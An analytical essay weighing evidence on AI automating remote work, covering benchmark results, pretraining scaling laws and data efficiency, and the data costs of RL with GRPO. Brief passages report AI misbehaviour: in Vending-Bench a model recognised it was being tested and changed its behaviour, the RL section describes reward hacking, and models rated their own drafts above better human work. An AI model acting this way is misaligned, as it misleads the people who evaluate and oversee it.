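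Mertens and colleagues call their pattern a rising tide, because newer models improve by similar amounts on short and long tasks and in most occupations. With METR's steeper slope, models would go quickly from failing nearly all tasks of a given length to completing nearly all of them, which the researchers call a crashing wave. Between the spring of 2024 and the summer of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. If that pace continues, success rates will reach 88 to 97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task. High reliability came more slowly, and even in the summer of 2025 the fitted formula gave 80% success only for tasks of about five minutes or less.

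Such even progress is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Patel's claim that developers must build each skill separately from expert examples. If that were true, we would expect large gains in the occupations for which developers had bought data and little change in the others. But O\*NET describes what people in an occupation typically do, so nearly all of these tasks are common, and many resemble text already on the internet. Broad training data could explain the even progress as easily as better learning could.

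The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't test learning on the job. Every prompt had to contain all the information the task required, and the models could not open files, use software or ask a colleague questions. The results therefore measure what AI can do once it has the necessary local knowledge. A firm adopting AI would have to supply that knowledge itself, which the researchers acknowledge may be difficult or expensive.

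In GDPval, a 2025 test by OpenAI, expert graders compared models' work with people's on tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the people. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, models did well when they were given the brief, the data and the requirements. They seemed to do less well in occupations that depend on building connections over time or working out what a client really wants. This fits Patel's account, but the occupations also differ in many other ways, and the models tested are more than a year old.

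### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index from larger pieces of work, most of which they bought from freelancers who had already done them for pay. It has 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. Each project comes with a written brief, any files the work requires, and the result the professional delivered.

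An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. They agreed 94.4% of the time. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent succeeds.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best of six agents, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. It would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so the projects it completed paid less than average. The researchers sorted the faults found in roughly 400 evaluations, and many pieces of work had more than one fault.

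| Fault | Share of AI deliverables in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between parts | 14.8% |

One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next, or a floor plan did not match the client's sketch. A freelancer would have noticed these mistakes on the first day, so they did not come from a lack of experience at the firm. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of them to the agents' inability to check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a design or trying out a game.

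The score has since risen rapidly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published thirteen months after the index, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort. Two other strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached about 21%.

Under the same illustrative costs as before, this difference in success rate determines whether training the model pays for itself. Suppose the model attempts every $200 project and a person redoes the failures at full price. Running the model and checking its work costs the employer $50 per project, so before training costs it breaks even at a 25% success rate. At 2.5%, it saves an average of $5 in fees per project and loses $45 overall, so it never recovers the cost of training. At 41.3%, it saves $82.60 and comes out $32.60 ahead, so training that cost $2 million pays for itself after about 61,000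 projects.

For freelance work, this is good evidence for Greenblatt's view. Agents went from almost useless to completing two projects in five on a test that gives them no opportunity to learn from a client, so learning on the job can't explain the improvement. The score doesn't isolate sample efficiency in training either, because developers could have achieved the same rise with better learning methods, more data or more computing time per project.

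The index is much weaker evidence about employees. The professional who did each project supplied its brief, and the researchers reviewed the material to make sure it was self-contained. They excluded work that requires contact with the client (such as tutoring), work in a team (such as project management), and work whose results take time to appear (such as getting a website to rank higher in search engines). A person doing any of these would learn from how others respond or from the results. An agent could score 100% on the index even if it would not improve over a year with the same employer.

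### Tests closer to an employee's work

The running cost in the break-even example came from a test of 91 knowledge-work tasks. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than Fable 5.2, came first on that test but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones, according to The Decoder, met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining information from several sources.

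This is close to the problem of local knowledge, since a long-serving employee would know which document to distrust and which old email explains the odd figure. But the models had the sources and failed to connect them, so they needed better reading and reasoning more than they needed to learn from fewer examples. The test doesn't separate these two needs, because a worker who had dealt with the same files for months would have less reasoning to do.

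In an early trial described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, an employee picked three tasks that people at the organization had done and that required long planning, creativity and taste. The employee spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get AI agents to do it without help. That is a realistic amount of time for a busy colleague to spend, but far less than the weeks a firm gives a new hire, so a poor briefing may have been the cause of a failure.

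Epoch AI followed with a larger test in November 2026, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

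These percentages are not comparable with scores on the Remote Labor Index, where each project either passes or fails. A model that got 82% of the marks on every task but never met the standard for passing would have an automation rate of zero.

On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Some of this could come from a lack of local knowledge. A finding's importance depends partly on what an organization's readers already know, and new researchers learn this from editors who cut their drafts. Settling for a first attempt is harder to explain this way, because even a new hire at Epoch AI would know that a draft needs revision. The results therefore depend on judgment and persistence as well as learning, and the test can't show how much each contributes because it didn't track improvement over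 months of feedback.

Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Greenblatt said that a model must judge its own work reliably to learn on the job as people do. A model that rates its own draft above a better one will learn the wrong lessons from practice, even if it needs little data to learn each one. Feedback from a colleague would correct this, but the model would then depend on someone to provide it.

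Few tests run long enough to show whether a model improves with experience. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench is a partial exception, because the model runs a simulated business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls Fable 5.2's gain on the Remote Labor Index large and important, but also relays Andon Labs' report that the model did disappointingly in Vending-Bench. It struggled with memory, negotiated badly and paid 40% more for its stock. It also recognized that it was being tested and suspected that failing suppliers and customer complaints were traps, so it placed small orders and gave up bulk discounts. The final balance can't separate the money it lost by forgetting earlier events from the money it lost by avoiding risks in what it had recognized as a test.

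## Pretraining: what larger models and repeated text can save

Web text may become scarce enough that developers have to care how much their models learn from each page. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. If that continues, developers will have far more computing power than fresh text to use it on. They could use the surplus to train larger models or to get more out of each page, and researchers have measured how much text both approaches save.

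### The Chinchilla law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find out how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power. They summarized the results in a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built to test it:

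L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average prediction error per token on text the model has not seen. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants the researchers estimated from their runs.

- **E** is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. Nobody can be sure what comes after "She ordered the", so some error is unavoidable.
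- **A/N^a** is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size.
- **B/D^b** is the extra error that comes from the limited amount of text.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in that fit and corrected E to 1.82, A to 482, B to 2,085, a to 0.348 and b to 0.366. Doubling the text cuts the data term by 18% with the original constants and by 22% with the corrected ones.

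The formula adds the size term to the data term, so a larger model doesn't change the error that comes from too little text. It can only compensate by reducing the error that comes from limited model size.

### What an infinitely large model would save

Patel used this property in his 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast to argue that larger models will not learn as efficiently as people. He calculated that even infinitely many parameters would reduce the text needed to reach a given loss by a factor of only about 10.

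Training a model takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a developer who doubles the parameters has to halve the tokens. The loss is lowest where a small percentage increase in one gains exactly as much as the matching decrease in the other loses. This happens when

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

The size term is then b/a times the data term, and the two together are 1 + b/a times the data term. If the model becomes infinitely large, its size term disappears. The data term can then grow to 1 + b/a times its old value before the loss is back where it started. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^b, the amount of text can shrink by a factor of

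(1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With the original constants, this is (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. The corrected constants give about 7.1. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) fitted the same formula to their own models in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, and their constants also give 8.5. Patel's figure is a little high, but the calculation is sound.

The formula can also predict how well an infinitely large model would do after one pass over 200 million tokens, Patel's estimate of the language a person takes in by adulthood.

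| Source of the constants | a | b | Text saved by an infinitely large model | Its loss after 200 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times | 3.64 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times | 3.73 |
| Qin and colleagues, 2026 | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times | 5.4 |

A loss of 3.64 is poor. An ordinary model with 69 million parameters would reach it after training on 1.7 billion tokens, according to the original scaling law, and leading models are tens of thousands of times larger. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve, because a factor of about 10 is far too small to explain the gap.

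This inference has several problems. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models on 5 to 500 billion tokens, so 200 million is one twenty-fifth of the smallest amount they used. The predictions in the last column also differ widely. Some of that variation comes from differences in the text and in how the researchers divided it into tokens, but it would still be unwise to rely on any of the predictions.

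The law also describes models that see each piece of text once. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single pass over 100 million tokens with many carefully tuned passes. After a single pass, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 72 million, with a loss of 5.30 against 4.87. After many passes, the larger model did better, with a loss of 3.34 against 3.62. So the training method can change both how much a model learns from a small amount of text and whether a larger model learns more.

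Nobody knows where people would fall on this scale. The law compares models with the same loss on web text, and by 2022 language models already predicted the next token better than people did. People's advantage is in what they can do with the language they have heard, which the loss measures only indirectly.

I therefore conclude from the calculation only that making present models larger, while training them in the same way, will not reduce the data they need by anything like a thousandfold. This doesn't establish that we need a new architecture, because a better training method could also put a transformer on a different scaling curve.

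### The brain as a very large network

Patel was replying to a popular explanation that humans learn efficiently simply because the brain is a much larger network. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and he estimates that a leading model has roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse does about as much as a parameter, the brain is 20 times larger.

Evolution might have produced such a network because an animal can learn only from what happens in its lifetime, but can grow a larger brain if it finds enough food. With so little data, the best strategy is a huge network. A developer with a fixed budget for computing power would waste money this way, so developers balance the size of a model against the amount of text.

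Under the Chinchilla law, making a balanced model 20 times larger reduces the text it needs by a factor of 4.5 with the original constants, or 4.1 with the corrected ones. Results from Xu and colleagues imply a similar reduction, by a factor of about 4, at a much smaller scale. Their model with 1.4 billion parameters averaged a loss of 3.35 on 100 million distinct tokens, and their fitted formula gives nearly the same loss, 3.34, for a model one-twentieth the size on 400 million tokens.

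Brain size could therefore plausibly explain a factor of 4 or 5, though the conversion from synapses to parameters is very uncertain. David Beniaguev and colleagues found in 2021 that imitating one detailed simulated neuron took an artificial network with five to eight layers, which suggests the brain's effective size could be much larger. But much of that detail may be useless. Under the Chinchilla law, even an infinitely large brain would gain only a factor of 7 to 8.5. A brain also differs from an enormous language model in other ways, such as learning throughout life and having cortical circuits that look little like a transformer's layers.

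### Repetition, regularization and ensembles

The simplest way to get more from a fixed body of text is to train on it several times. According to *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026), a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, and that further passes rapidly became less useful.

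After enough passes over the same text, the model overfits. It memorizes details that don't help it predict other text, and its loss on new text starts to rise. Muennighoff's formula can't describe this rise, and Kim and colleagues note that his team left out most of the overfitted runs when they fitted it.

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing power. They began with the standard recipe, tuning the number of passes over the text and the size of the model, and reached a loss of 3.75 at best. More parameters hardly helped, and a model with 1.4 billion did worse than one with 600 million.

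They then made the weight decay much stronger. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each training step, so a weight tends to stay large only if the training text keeps pushing it up. This makes it harder for the model to memorize individual passages. Techniques that discourage memorization like this are called regularization. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the best value for the largest models was 3.2. Larger models now did steadily better, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

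Averaging the predictions of a group of models, called an ensemble, helped further. Kim and colleagues trained each model on the same text in a different order and with different starting weights, so that each learned somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the 3.43 limit for a single infinitely large model. The estimated limit for an ensemble of infinitely many infinitely large models was 3.17, and the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it.

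That figure depends on extrapolating to infinity twice. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, made up of five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75, and their best single model reduced it by a factor of 2.09. These are still large gains from simple changes to an ordinary transformer.

Running an ensemble takes as much compute as running all its members, but a developer can avoid most of this through distillation, which means training one model on text that another has generated. Kim and colleagues distilled eight models into one the size of a single member and kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Even distilling a single model into a new copy of itself reduced the loss, as long as they mixed the generated text with the original.

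Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a benchmark that limits training data to 100 million tokens of web text but doesn't limit computing power, pushed ensembles further. In March 2026, Q Labs reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched what a standard model would learn from a billion tokens, ten times as much data. The ensemble had 180 parameters per token of text, whereas the Chinchilla recipe has about one parameter per 20 tokens.

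### Hiding parts of the text

A masked diffusion language model usually has the same transformer layout as an ordinary language model, but it learns to fill in tokens hidden at random throughout a passage instead of predicting the next token. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same passage gives the model a new prediction task every time.

Two groups reported in 2025 that diffusion models did better than ordinary ones when text was scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with 257-million-parameter models trained on 100 million tokens. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss fell to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42. The ordinary model was not necessarily better, because the diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss. But most of the reported advantage came from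 comparing diffusion with a poorly regularized ordinary model.

Hiding tokens still helps a little. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token both from the original text and from a copy with up to half of the tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped as much as training on about 1.3 times as much text at 200 to 400 million tokens, but only 1.06 times as much at 100 million. The 10-point gain they report on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, is less impressive than it sounds, because the score rose from 45% to 55% and guessing gets 50%.

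### Synthetic text and artificial patterns

Another approach is to generate new training text from the old. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a method from 2025, developers find pairs of similar documents in their collection, train a model to write one document of a pair from the other, and use that model to write new documents from the whole collection. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it doesn't directly teach a model that two pages discuss the same idea in different ways. The new documents add some of that information.

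In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, the method beat plain repetition. It achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much distinct text. If accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text, that equals the gain from about 6 times as much text (20^0.6). This estimate is rough and uses the best reported result.

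Pre-pretraining instead trains the model on artificial patterns before it sees any language. Lee and colleagues (2026) took theirs from neural cellular automata, grids of symbols in which a randomly generated rule repeatedly updates every cell according to its neighbors. To predict the next grid, a model has to work out the rule from the earlier ones. The hope is that it will learn to find hidden rules in general and then need less text to learn language. Lee and colleagues reported improvements of about 6% in perplexity, a measure of prediction error equal to the exponential of the loss.

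Stern and colleagues re-examined this result in October 2026. They reproduced an improvement of 5.4%, then changed the size of the random numbers in the model's initial token representations. This change alone improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9.0%. When both models had the change, the artificial patterns no longer gave an advantage.

Earlier comparisons with natural text probably favored the artificial patterns. Those studies had split the natural-language training into two phases as well, and reset the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) between them. In Stern and colleagues' tests, this reset made the natural-language model worse.

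With the same total computing power, pre-pretraining on artificial patterns never gave a lower loss than training on natural text alone. Even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, repeating them worked better. Pre-pretraining with extra computing power helped at 50 and 100 million tokens, which is close to the amount of language a child hears, but the benefit was gone at a billion. Models also began to forget the artificial patterns as soon as language training started. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented this but did not clearly improve the models' language.

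### Where the gains run out

Three scaling laws published between May and July 2026 are meant to describe training on scarce text more accurately than the Chinchilla law. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting that grows with the number of passes over the text and with model size. Beyond a certain number of passes, more repetition makes the model worse, and the computing power is better used to train a larger model. Strong weight decay reduces the penalty by about 70%.

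The June law, from Xu and colleagues, changes how size and data combine:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

U is the number of distinct tokens, and α and ρ are fitted constants. Because the formula adds the size and data terms before raising the sum to a power, large models gain more from extra text than small ones, which can't make full use of it. Xu and colleagues fitted this law and the Chinchilla form to results from 100 to 300 million tokens, then predicted the losses at 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 for the new law and 0.031 for the Chinchilla form.

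The June law also gives a limit of about 3.30 for an infinitely large model trained on 100 million tokens. The model with 1.4 billion parameters had already reached 3.35, so making it larger could have helped only slightly, at least with that training method.

Qin and colleagues published the July law, which estimates how much fresh text a repeated or paraphrased token is worth. They replace D in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of text,

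D × [1 + R(1 − e^(−r/R))],

where r is the number of extra passes and R is a ceiling on what they can add. If R is 4, for example, three extra passes are worth about 2.1 fresh copies of the text, and even endless repetition can make the text worth only five times its actual size.

Qin and colleagues calculate that four passes over the text are about right for a model with 3 billion parameters trained at the Chinchilla ratio of text to parameters, and that larger models or more text need fewer. Paraphrasing works better than repetition for small models with little text, but they expect it to become ineffective from about 7 billion parameters. Their largest model had only 600 million parameters, so the estimates for 3 billion and 7 billion are extrapolations. They also used a small model to write all the paraphrases. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which writes new documents rather than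 rewording old ones, still helped at 6 billion parameters.

Whether the savings shrink with scale matters a great deal for leading models, and the evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues found similar savings with between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens and expect them to persist. Qin and colleagues used up to 30 billion distinct tokens and found that repetition became less valuable, but they didn't test ensembles. So the evidence for diminishing returns is fairly good for repetition, but the question is still open for ensembles. None of these experiments came near the trillions of tokens that developers use.

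### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. Its two standard tracks allow 10 million and 100 million words (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Entrants may now go through the text at most ten times, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that computing power is not limited.

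*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues) reports that starting with simple text was still a common approach in 2025, but the most effective entries changed the architecture, the training objective or the training procedure. The winners included a diffusion language model and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some parts of its network for each token. On the 10-million-word track, the winner for language ability learned to fill in hidden words and adjusted which ones it hid during training. This fits the finding that hiding words helps when text is scarce, although the challenge doesn't show how well the winners would do against ordinary models with strong weight decay.

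For the 2026 round, BabyLM added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. On September 8, the leading entry on the public leaderboard for 10 million words came from Qiushi Engine, an autonomous AI research system. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes how the system developed the entry. Qiushi Engine rewrote some of the text more compactly to make room for additional material. Later in training, it hid nearby clues so that the model had to use information from earlier in the passage. It also trained the model to keep its existing predictions on ordinary text.

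The entry scored 42.25, against 41.80 for the best from another team. These scores average nine tests, two of which measure resemblance to human reading and word learning, so they are not percentages of language learned. The results on individual tests are more informative. Yang and colleagues compared ten leading entries, which chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 67 to 73% of the time, where guessing gets 50%. They scored 36 to 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing gets 37.5%, and only 17 to 29% on keeping track of objects as a text describes someone moving them.

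So although the best models in the first BabyLM round nearly matched people in grammar after training on 100 million words, that result doesn't extend to everything a child learns. A child has heard 10 million words by somewhere between 17 months and five years of age, and a five-year-old can easily say where a toy went after someone moved it. But the child has also watched people move toys, while these models have only read about it.

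### What the savings add up to

The factors in the table below can't simply be multiplied, because the researchers measured them against different baselines.

| Method | Equivalent increase in text | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely large model | 7–8.5 times | Balanced model, one pass | Chinchilla law |
| Four passes | Nearly 4 times | One pass | Trained models |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 2.1 times | Tuned repetition | Trained model, 200 million tokens |
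| Strong weight decay, five models | 3.75 times | Tuned repetition | Trained models, 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited ensemble | 5.17 times | Tuned repetition | Extrapolation |
| Slowrun ensemble | 10 times | Standard model | Trained models, 100 million tokens |
| Hiding tokens as well | 1.3 times | Strong weight decay | Extrapolation from 200–400 million tokens |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | Up to about 6 times | Repetition | Rough conversion from test scores |
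| Pre-pretraining on artificial patterns | None | Natural text, equal computing power | Trained models |

We can reasonably multiply the savings from repetition and the unlimited ensemble, because Kim and colleagues measured the ensemble's gain against models that already repeated the text. This gives 4 × 5.17, or about 21 times. The ensemble's members are infinitely large, so this figure already includes the benefit of a larger model, and a brain-sized network would not add another factor of 7.

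Also multiplying by 1.3 for hidden tokens and 6 for synthetic documents would bring the total to about 160, which is probably too high. Most of these methods work partly by preventing memorization, so once one of them has done that, the others add less. Diffusion models lost nearly all of their advantage for this reason when the models they were compared with got stronger weight decay.

By Patel's figures, with the conversion to tokens corrected, leading models train on 36,000 to 360,000 times as much language as a person takes in. A saving of 21 times would cut that gap to about 1,700 to 17,000 times, and a saving of 160 times would cut it to about 220 to 2,200. If sensory experience also counts as data, Patel's estimate of the gap is 100 to 10,000 times, which is much less certain. The smaller saving would cut that to between 5 and 500 times, and the larger one could close the gap entirely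 if it is near the low end of the range. Known methods therefore probably can't close the gap in language, but they could close a good part of it without replacing the transformer.

An employer would care more about how much text a trained model needs to improve at one subject. Kim and colleagues tested this by continuing the pretraining of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a standard run on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The researchers count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but they tuned only the smaller run, and tuning might have improved the larger one too. Even 4 billion tokens is about 3 billion words, or 14 times what Patel estimates a person hears and reads by adulthood, and all of it was for one subject.

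## Reinforcement learning and expert examples: what each new skill costs in data

Developers usually add a workplace skill after pretraining, using expert examples and reinforcement learning. The amount of data needed depends on how many examples and practice tasks the skill requires and how much the model learns from each attempt.

### How a laboratory adds a skill

Suppose a laboratory wants its model to reconcile company accounts. The work typically goes like this:

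1. Accountants work through sample cases and write down each step, and developers fine-tune the model on these demonstrations. Where a case has no single right answer, the accountants also write a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain and the marks for each item.
2. Engineers build a practice environment. Here it might be a copy of an accounting program filled with invented ledgers, plus a checker that compares the model's final balance with the correct one.
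3. The model then practices with RL. It attempts each case many times, the checker scores every rollout, and the updated model tries again.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of such training at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first model it describes, R1-Zero, skipped the demonstrations and went straight from pretraining to RL on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Each update used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. Over 10,400 updates, the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

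The run took 5.3 million rollouts and went through its questions 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 questions and 26 attempts at each. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes an earlier DeepSeek model, reports 64 rollouts per question on about 144,000 questions. Both 26 and 64 are well below the hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task that Patel gives, though other laboratories may use more. His broader comparison with students still holds, since someone who did ten problems a day would need 57 years to finish 208,000.

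R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the team began training the finished model, R1, with several thousand examples of readable reasoning. A model fine-tuned on these scored 71.7% on a test of following instructions, against R1-Zero's 46.6%, but only 59.0% on the AIME. RL then raised the AIME score to 74.0%. The team had the model generate many answers, kept the best, and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 training samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). After fine-tuning on these and a last round of RL, R1 reached 79.8% on the AIME.

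So the first demonstrations made the model easier to use without making it better at mathematics. Guo and colleagues conclude that hard questions, a reliable checker and computing power matter more than large-scale human annotation. This counts against Patel's view that developers need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. But mathematics is a favorable case, because the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text contained a lot of worked mathematics and code, and the model could already solve some competition problems before RL began. Accounting is a less favorable case, because few web pages show how an accountant sorts out a particular company's ledgers.

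### Group relative policy optimization

A rollout's score means little without something to compare it with, because half marks might be excellent on one task and poor on another. An older method trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the score that the model should expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, compares each rollout with the model's other attempts at the same task instead. Rollout i gets an advantage of

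A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where r_i is its score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group's scores. If the advantage is positive, training makes every token in the rollout more probable, and if it is negative, less probable. The method also limits how far a single update can move these probabilities.

If two of eight rollouts in a group pass, and each pass scores 1 and each failure 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each pass then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58.

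| Passes out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight rollouts fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, but programs add a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing about the task, even though it may have written hundreds of thousands of tokens. *RePO* (2025) points out that the same thing happens when every rollout succeeds, so very easy tasks also waste computing power.

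If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, the chance that every attempt in a group fails is 0.99 to the power of the group's size, or 92% for eight rollouts, 85% for 16 and 53% for 64. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often use far more samples per task with GRPO than with other methods, because GRPO scores each answer only relative to the others in its group.

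GRPO also assigns credit crudely. When a model makes a mistake and then corrects it, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction, whereas an accountant reviewing a trainee's work would point to the faulty line. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step separately, but this requires another model to judge the steps. The R1 team avoided such judges for reasoning tasks because, in long training runs, a model tends to learn to score well without doing the task, a problem known as reward hacking.

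### How much a pass or a failure can teach

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a learner can get from each result. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At a success rate of 1%, this is 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits, so the model needs at least 12 attempts to gain one bit. In a 2025 essay on this subject for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compares it with learning from the right answer, which gives −log₂ p bits.

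| Success rate | Most that a pass-or-fail result gives | What the right answer gives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits | 7 |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits | 82 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 10 bits | 870 |

A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay objected that the two columns are not comparable. If there are only two possible answers, failing with one reveals the other, so an attempt should teach as much as a demonstration. This is correct for two answers but matters much less when there are many. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 possible answers gains 6.6 bits from being shown the right one and 0.08 from learning whether a single guess is correct.

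Patel adds that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes roughly the same amount of computing. Most of the computing needed to go from one success in 100,000 to one in two would therefore go into the range where each rollout provides almost no information. Demonstrations let a developer skip much of that range. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 10% before RL starts makes each rollout up to 41 times as informative.

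A full written solution widens the difference, because the model learns from every token in it. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a token of text offers about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. Ten thousand tokens of text could therefore supply 30,000 bits, while a reasoning rollout of the same length supplies at most one. A long agentic task might take a million tokens to supply that much.

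Ord warns that these figures are upper limits, and that many of the bits in ordinary text are useless to the user, such as the exact wording of a hasty message-board comment. Whether the model succeeded at its task is nearly always worth knowing. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives this as the main reason RL works so well. Pretraining supplies a lot of information about predicting text, but most of it is noise for any particular task, whereas the few bits from RL are all about succeeding at that task. The essay also notes that RL often produces strong gains within ten updates.

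Counting bits is a poor way to predict how much a pretrained model will improve, as R1-Zero shows. The checker graded 5.3 million answers, and at one bit per answer, those grades come to less than 0.7 megabytes. By Ord's estimate, pretraining had made about 5.5 terabytes available to the underlying model, about 8 million times as much, yet training on the grades raised the model's AIME score fivefold.

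Patel's argument is better at predicting where RL will fail. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* agrees with him that a model must already succeed at a reasonable rate before RL can work, and that RL could not teach a language from scratch. Developers raise that initial success rate with "mid-training", which continues pretraining on material that resembles the behavior they want.

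### Bringing tasks into distribution

Mid-training, demonstrations and RL all bring a task into the training distribution. The total data needed to automate remote work depends on how many similar tasks a model learns along with each one it is trained on. For example, a laboratory that trains a model to reconcile one kind of account needs separate data for the other kinds only if the skill doesn't transfer.

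Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and founder of DeepLearning.AI, thinks much of this is still piecemeal. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he describes researchers laboriously gathering and cleaning data for one programming language or one niche in finance, and building many practice environments to teach a model to use a web browser. Ord expects RL to make models deeply skilled in the areas developers choose and less impressive elsewhere. He recalls that training DeepMind's agents on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another.

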